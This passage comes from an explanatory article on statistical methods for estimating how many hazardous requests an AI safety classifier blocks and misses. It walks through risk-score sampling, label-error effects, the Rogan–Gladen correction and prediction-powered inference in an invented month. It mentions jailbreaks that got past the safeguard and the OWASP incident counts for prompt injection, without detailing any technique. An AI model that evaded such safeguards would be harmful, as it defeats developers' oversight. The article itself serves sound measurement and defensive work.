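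A developer can also rely on the scores too heavily. In the Pinterest simulation, raising γ from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval about 46% narrower. At γ = 4, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. Low-scoring items were so unlikely to be selected that the few selected each stood for a very large number of others and dominated the estimate.

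### What happens to misses that score low

Suppose the developer in the invented month scores every allowed request, and the 50,000 riskiest contain 40 of the 50 misses. The other 10 misses look ordinary and are among the remaining 9,944,050 requests. The developer can again label 20,000 requests, and takes 15,000 of them from the risky group.

| Invented group | Requests | Misses | Labels | Misses found, on average | Each one found counts as |
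|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Riskiest | 50,000 | 40 | 15,000 | 12 | 3.3 |
| All others | 9,944,050 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.005 | 1,989 |

About 199 of every 200 such samples contain no low-scoring miss and give an estimate of around 40, which is a fifth too low. The other one contains a low-scoring miss and gives an estimate of about 2,030. The estimates still average 50, but that is little help to a developer that draws only one sample.

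Reporting the two groups separately is therefore better. In the risky group, the developer can estimate 40 misses, give or take 19. In the other group, it found none among the 5,000 requests it checked, which is compatible with almost 6,000 misses in the whole group.

This example also relies on an optimistic assumption about the risk score. Sampling with the score finds 120 times as many misses as plain random sampling, far more than the 6- to 11-fold gains at Pinterest. With an elevenfold gain, 20,000 labels would yield about one miss.

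The blocking classifier would be a poor source of risk scores because it has already failed on these requests. A slower model run afterwards would be better, and the developer could raise a request's score if the same account had several recent blocks.

### Why label errors matter most on allowed traffic

A labeller that wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless requests as hazardous would add only 5 false alarms to the 950 real hazards among the blocked requests in the invented month. Among the allowed requests, it would add about 10,000 false alarms to the 50 real misses. A developer that counted all those false alarms as misses would calculate a failure probability of 91% instead of 5%.

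Labelling only a sample doesn't solve this. In the two-group sample above, the labeller would wrongly mark about 5 of the 5,000 low-scoring requests. Each of those 5 counts as 1,989 requests in the estimate, so these errors would produce nearly all of the 10,000 false misses.

Overlooking real hazards does much less damage. If the labeller recognized only 90% of the misses, the count would fall from 50 to 45. Dobi and colleagues give the general rule, where θ is the true prevalence, and r and f are the labeller's recall and false positive rate:

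relative error ≈ f / θ − (1 − r + f)

The second part can never much exceed 100%, but f / θ grows without limit as hazards become rarer. If 0.1% of items are violations and the labeller has a false positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 90%, the measured rate is about 90% too high. Pinterest therefore concentrates on reducing false positives when it writes instructions for its labelling models. When a measurement suddenly rises, Pinterest relabels the same items and sends those with the most influence on the estimate to experts.

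An AI developer can remove most of these errors by having experts check only the requests that an automatic labeller marks as hazardous. In the sample of 20,000, that would be about 32 requests, of which 12 are real misses. One expert could read them all in under three hours.

Blocked requests are harder to label than ordinary traffic because many harmless ones concern the same subjects as hazardous ones. If the labeller mislabelled 5% of the harmless blocks as hazardous, it would add 250 false hazards to the 950 real ones. That error would be serious, but far smaller than counting 10,000 misses when there were 50.

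### Working backwards from the block rate

An analyst who already knows a safeguard's error rates might hope to calculate prevalence without labelling any blocks. Rogan and Gladen published the standard formula in 1978, for medical screening tests. It rearranges the equation for the block rate to give prevalence:

prevalence = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

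In the invented month, the observed rate is 0.0595% and recall is 95%. The formula gives the right answer if the false positive rate is also correct, but small errors in that rate make the answer badly wrong.

| False positive rate used | Calculated prevalence | Hazardous requests implied |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.05% (correct) | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 0.055% | 0.005% | about 470 |
| 0.06% | below zero | about −50 |

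The calculation is sensitive to small errors in the false positive rate because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. The correct difference is only 0.0095 percentage points, so overestimating the false positive rate by 0.005 points removes about half of it. An error in recall has little effect. Using 90% instead of 95% would raise the calculated prevalence only from 0.01% to 0.0106%.

To measure a false positive rate of 0.05% to within 0.005 percentage points, the developer would need about 770,000 requests known to be harmless. Even then, the number of hazardous requests calculated from that rate could be off by half. Labelling 600 blocks gives the number of hazardous blocks to within about 18%, and that estimate can't fall below zero. The developer still has to combine it with an estimate of the hazardous requests that weren't blocked, but direct labelling is much safer when hazards are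 rare.

The formula works well when hazards are common. If 5% of requests were hazardous, using a false positive rate of 0.06% instead of 0.05% would change the estimate only from 5% to 4.99%. Pinterest normally reports its measurements uncorrected and applies the formula once the labeller's false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the invented log, the safeguard's false positive rate is 84% of the block rate, so the correction is badly needed, but a small error in the false positive rate would change the result too much for it to be trusted.

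Impossible results occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the formula to correct the rates at which language models recommended items missing from a catalogue. For one dataset of films, one of the error rates was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected values were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of scientific papers, sets such values to zero. This is a common convention, but it makes a failed correction look like evidence that the true rate is zero.

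A corrected value can also be possible but so imprecise that it is nearly useless. In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) used the same formula to estimate how often language models agree with authoritarian statements. For one model, the corrected estimate was 52%, with a confidence interval from 33% to 100%.

A false positive rate is easiest to measure on data known to contain few or no true positives. To estimate how many research papers were written by AI, Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, first ran a detector on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, before such writing was common. It wrongly attributed 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers to AI. An AI developer has no past month that it knows to be free of hazardous requests. It could use traffic from vetted customers, but their false positive rate might be very different from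 that of other users, as it was between the two kinds of paper.

Recall also has to use the same unit as the observed rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a language model checking the work of AI agents handling transactions had a recall of only about 20%. That recall was calculated over patterns of failure, but the formula needed recall for single conversation turns, so the paper describes its corrected values as rough illustrations. The checker had also flagged nothing in the main batch of conversations, and the formula can't recover a number of failures from zero flags.

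### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines cheap automatic labels on every item with expert labels on a random sample. The sample shows how far the automatic labels are off on average, and the analyst subtracts that error:

corrected rate = automatic rate on all items − (automatic rate − expert rate, both on the sample)

Suppose an automatic labeller marks 20% of the 5,950 blocks as hazardous. In a random sample of 600, it marks 120 as hazardous, while experts find 96. The labeller's rate is therefore 4 percentage points too high, and the corrected rate is 16%. If the labeller correctly marks 95% of the hazardous blocks, combining its labels with the experts' shrinks the margin of error from about 3 points to 2. The estimate is then 950 hazardous blocks, give or take about 110. Experts working without the labeller would need to read almost 1,500 blocks to get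 the same margin of error.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the method's corrected estimate is right on average even when the automatic labels are biased. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), treating those labels as observations is invalid and leads researchers to report too many effects that don't exist. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the method's estimates vary less in large samples than those from the Rogan–Gladen correction.

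The Rogan–Gladen correction may still be more convenient. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that an analyst can reuse a labeller's measured error rates in new settings if those rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the labeller's average error, which changes with prevalence, so each new month needs its own sample.

Even with prediction-powered inference, a plain random sample of allowed requests gives too imprecise an estimate of the misses. If a labeller with a false positive rate of 0.1% read all the allowed requests and experts checked 20,000 of them at random, the experts would find about 20 false labels. Chance variation in that number alone would give the estimate a margin of error of roughly 4,400, when the true number of misses is 50. The experts need to check the requests that the labeller marked as hazardous, because all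 of its false positives are among them.

### Two corrected counts

*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (Relins and Birks, 2026) estimates how often UK police deal with people who show signs of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence or homelessness. The researchers split 2,977 incident logs into 3,850 passages and ran a small language model on each passage five times for each of the four signs. They used its answers to sort the passages into "no evidence", "uncertain" and "strong evidence", and people then reviewed 250 of the passages.

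To correct the totals, Relins and Birks drew 10,000 random resamples of the reviewed passages. For each resample, they calculated how often each label should have been a different one, then relabelled all the passages at those rates. The spread of the results gave a confidence interval.

| Logs on mental ill health | Model's labels | After correction (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uncertain | 17.3% | 5.7% (2.8–9.3%) |
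| Strong evidence | 12.1% | 17.1% (15.1–19.3%) |
| Any evidence | 29.4% | 22.9% (19.4–26.7%) |

The uncertain category shrank by two-thirds, but the share of logs with any evidence fell by less than a quarter, because some uncertain cases turned out to be strong ones. The correction was larger for homelessness, which fell from 9.7% of logs to 2.9%. The model had often counted hotel or hospital stays as evidence of homelessness.

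The interval for homelessness, 2.1% to 4.0%, is probably too narrow. The reviewers agreed with the model on all 171 passages it had marked "no evidence", so its error rate on those passages was zero in every resample. But the true error rate could be as high as about 1.8% and a sample of 171 could still contain no errors. Across the 2,687 logs in that category, that rate would add about 47 cases to the corrected total of 87. Estimates from a block log have the same problem when reviewers find no hazardous requests in a sample of low-scoring ones.

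The police study also shows that similar totals can describe different events. Control-room staff had flagged 358 of the logs for mental ill health, and the model found strong evidence of it in 361, but only 141 logs were in both groups. Likewise, if an AI developer's block count matched an outside estimate of dangerous requests, the developer could not assume that the blocked requests were the dangerous ones.

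Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, corrected counts of security incidents. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, publishes a list of the ten main risks to applications built on language models. Lambros and Wilson are leaders of that project, but their analysis is not an official OWASP release. They compared the experts' ranking of risks with 6,639 incident reports, which three language models had sorted into 20 categories.

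Precision ranged from 93% for prompt injection down to 13% for attacks on the databases that models use to look up text. Someone counting the raw labels in the second category would have been wrong about seven times out of eight. Precision and recall together correct a count:

true count ≈ labelled count × precision / recall

If a category had 100 labelled reports, a precision of 13% and a recall of 50%, the true count would be about 26. Low precision by itself lowers the estimate, and only low recall can raise it, although Lambros and Wilson write that low-precision categories get large upward corrections.

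Their Bayesian correction starts with a range of plausible values for each error rate, narrows the range using the labelled examples, and carries the remaining uncertainty into the result. They publish corrected ranks, not corrected counts. Prompt injection, which experts ranked first, came 12th by incidents, with a 90% interval from 4th to 18th. Most of the intervals covered ten or more places, so the data provide little evidence about the order of most risks.

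Part of that uncertainty comes from missing labels. For reports about harm to society, the researchers had no measured recall in 16 of the 20 categories, so they assumed it was around 1%. At that recall, there would be about a hundred real incidents for every one found. If an AI developer guessed its safeguard's recall in this way, its estimated total would depend more on the guess than on the log.

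A single reviewer judged the 1,200 reports used to measure most of the errors. The reviewer disagreed with the language models' consensus on about 900 reports before seeing their votes, but on only 553 afterwards. The votes may have drawn attention to details the reviewer had missed, or they may have swayed the reviewer's judgement. Lambros and Wilson kept the first judgements on record, which at least lets others see the difference.

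### The steps, applied to the invented month

1. The developer fixes the policy version and the unit of counting, and removes requests that software resent automatically. The figures below count single requests by content.
2. Experts label 600 randomly chosen blocks without seeing the classifier's scores. They find 96 hazardous requests, which implies 950 in the whole log.
3. A model other than the blocking classifier gives every allowed request a risk score, and the developer separates the 50,000 riskiest from the rest.
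4. An automatic labeller reads all 50,000 of these and a random million of the others. At the speed of Pinterest's system, this takes about a day.
5. Experts check all of the roughly 1,090 requests that the labeller marks as hazardous, which takes about 90 hours. They confirm 40 misses in the risky group and, in the likeliest case, one in the other.
6. The developer reweights the misses. The 40 count once each, because the labeller read the whole group. The other one counts as 9.9, because the labeller read about a tenth of its group. The total is 50.
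7. Experts test the labeller on jailbreaks known to have worked. If it recognizes only 80% of them, the developer divides the number of misses by 0.8.

The table assumes that the labeller recognizes every miss and that each sample contains the most likely number of hazardous requests. A real sample would usually contain somewhat more or fewer. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals.

| Invented month | Read directly from the log | After labelling | Range |
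|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hazardous requests blocked | 5,950 | 950 | 775–1,125 |
| Misses | 0 | 50 | 40–95 |
| All hazardous requests | 5,950 | 1,000 | 825–1,180 |
| Precision | 100% | 16% | 13–19% |
| Prevalence | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.008–0.012% |
| Failure probability | 0% | 5% | 4–9% |

The upper end of the range for misses is much further from the estimate than the lower end, because only one miss was found among the labelled low-scoring requests. Finding one miss in a tenth of a group is compatible with as many as 55 in the whole group. Labelling another million low-scoring requests would narrow the range more than labelling extra blocks would.

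Counting malicious actors needs different weights. If each block has about a 10% chance of being in a sample of 600, the sample would include at least one block from a person with 18 blocks about 85% of the time, but would usually leave out a person with only one. For each malicious actor found in the sample, the developer should look up all of that person's blocks in the log and count the person as 1 divided by the chance that at least one of those blocks would be sampled. If the sample included 17 malicious actors with 18 blocks each in the log, the estimate would be 17 / 0.85, or 20. This method requires correct links between accounts and people, and it leaves out anyone who was never blocked.

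All these ranges describe the month the developer sampled. A forecast for the next month would need a wider range, because 40 of the 50 misses came from eight people, and the total could change considerably if a few of them left or shared their methods.
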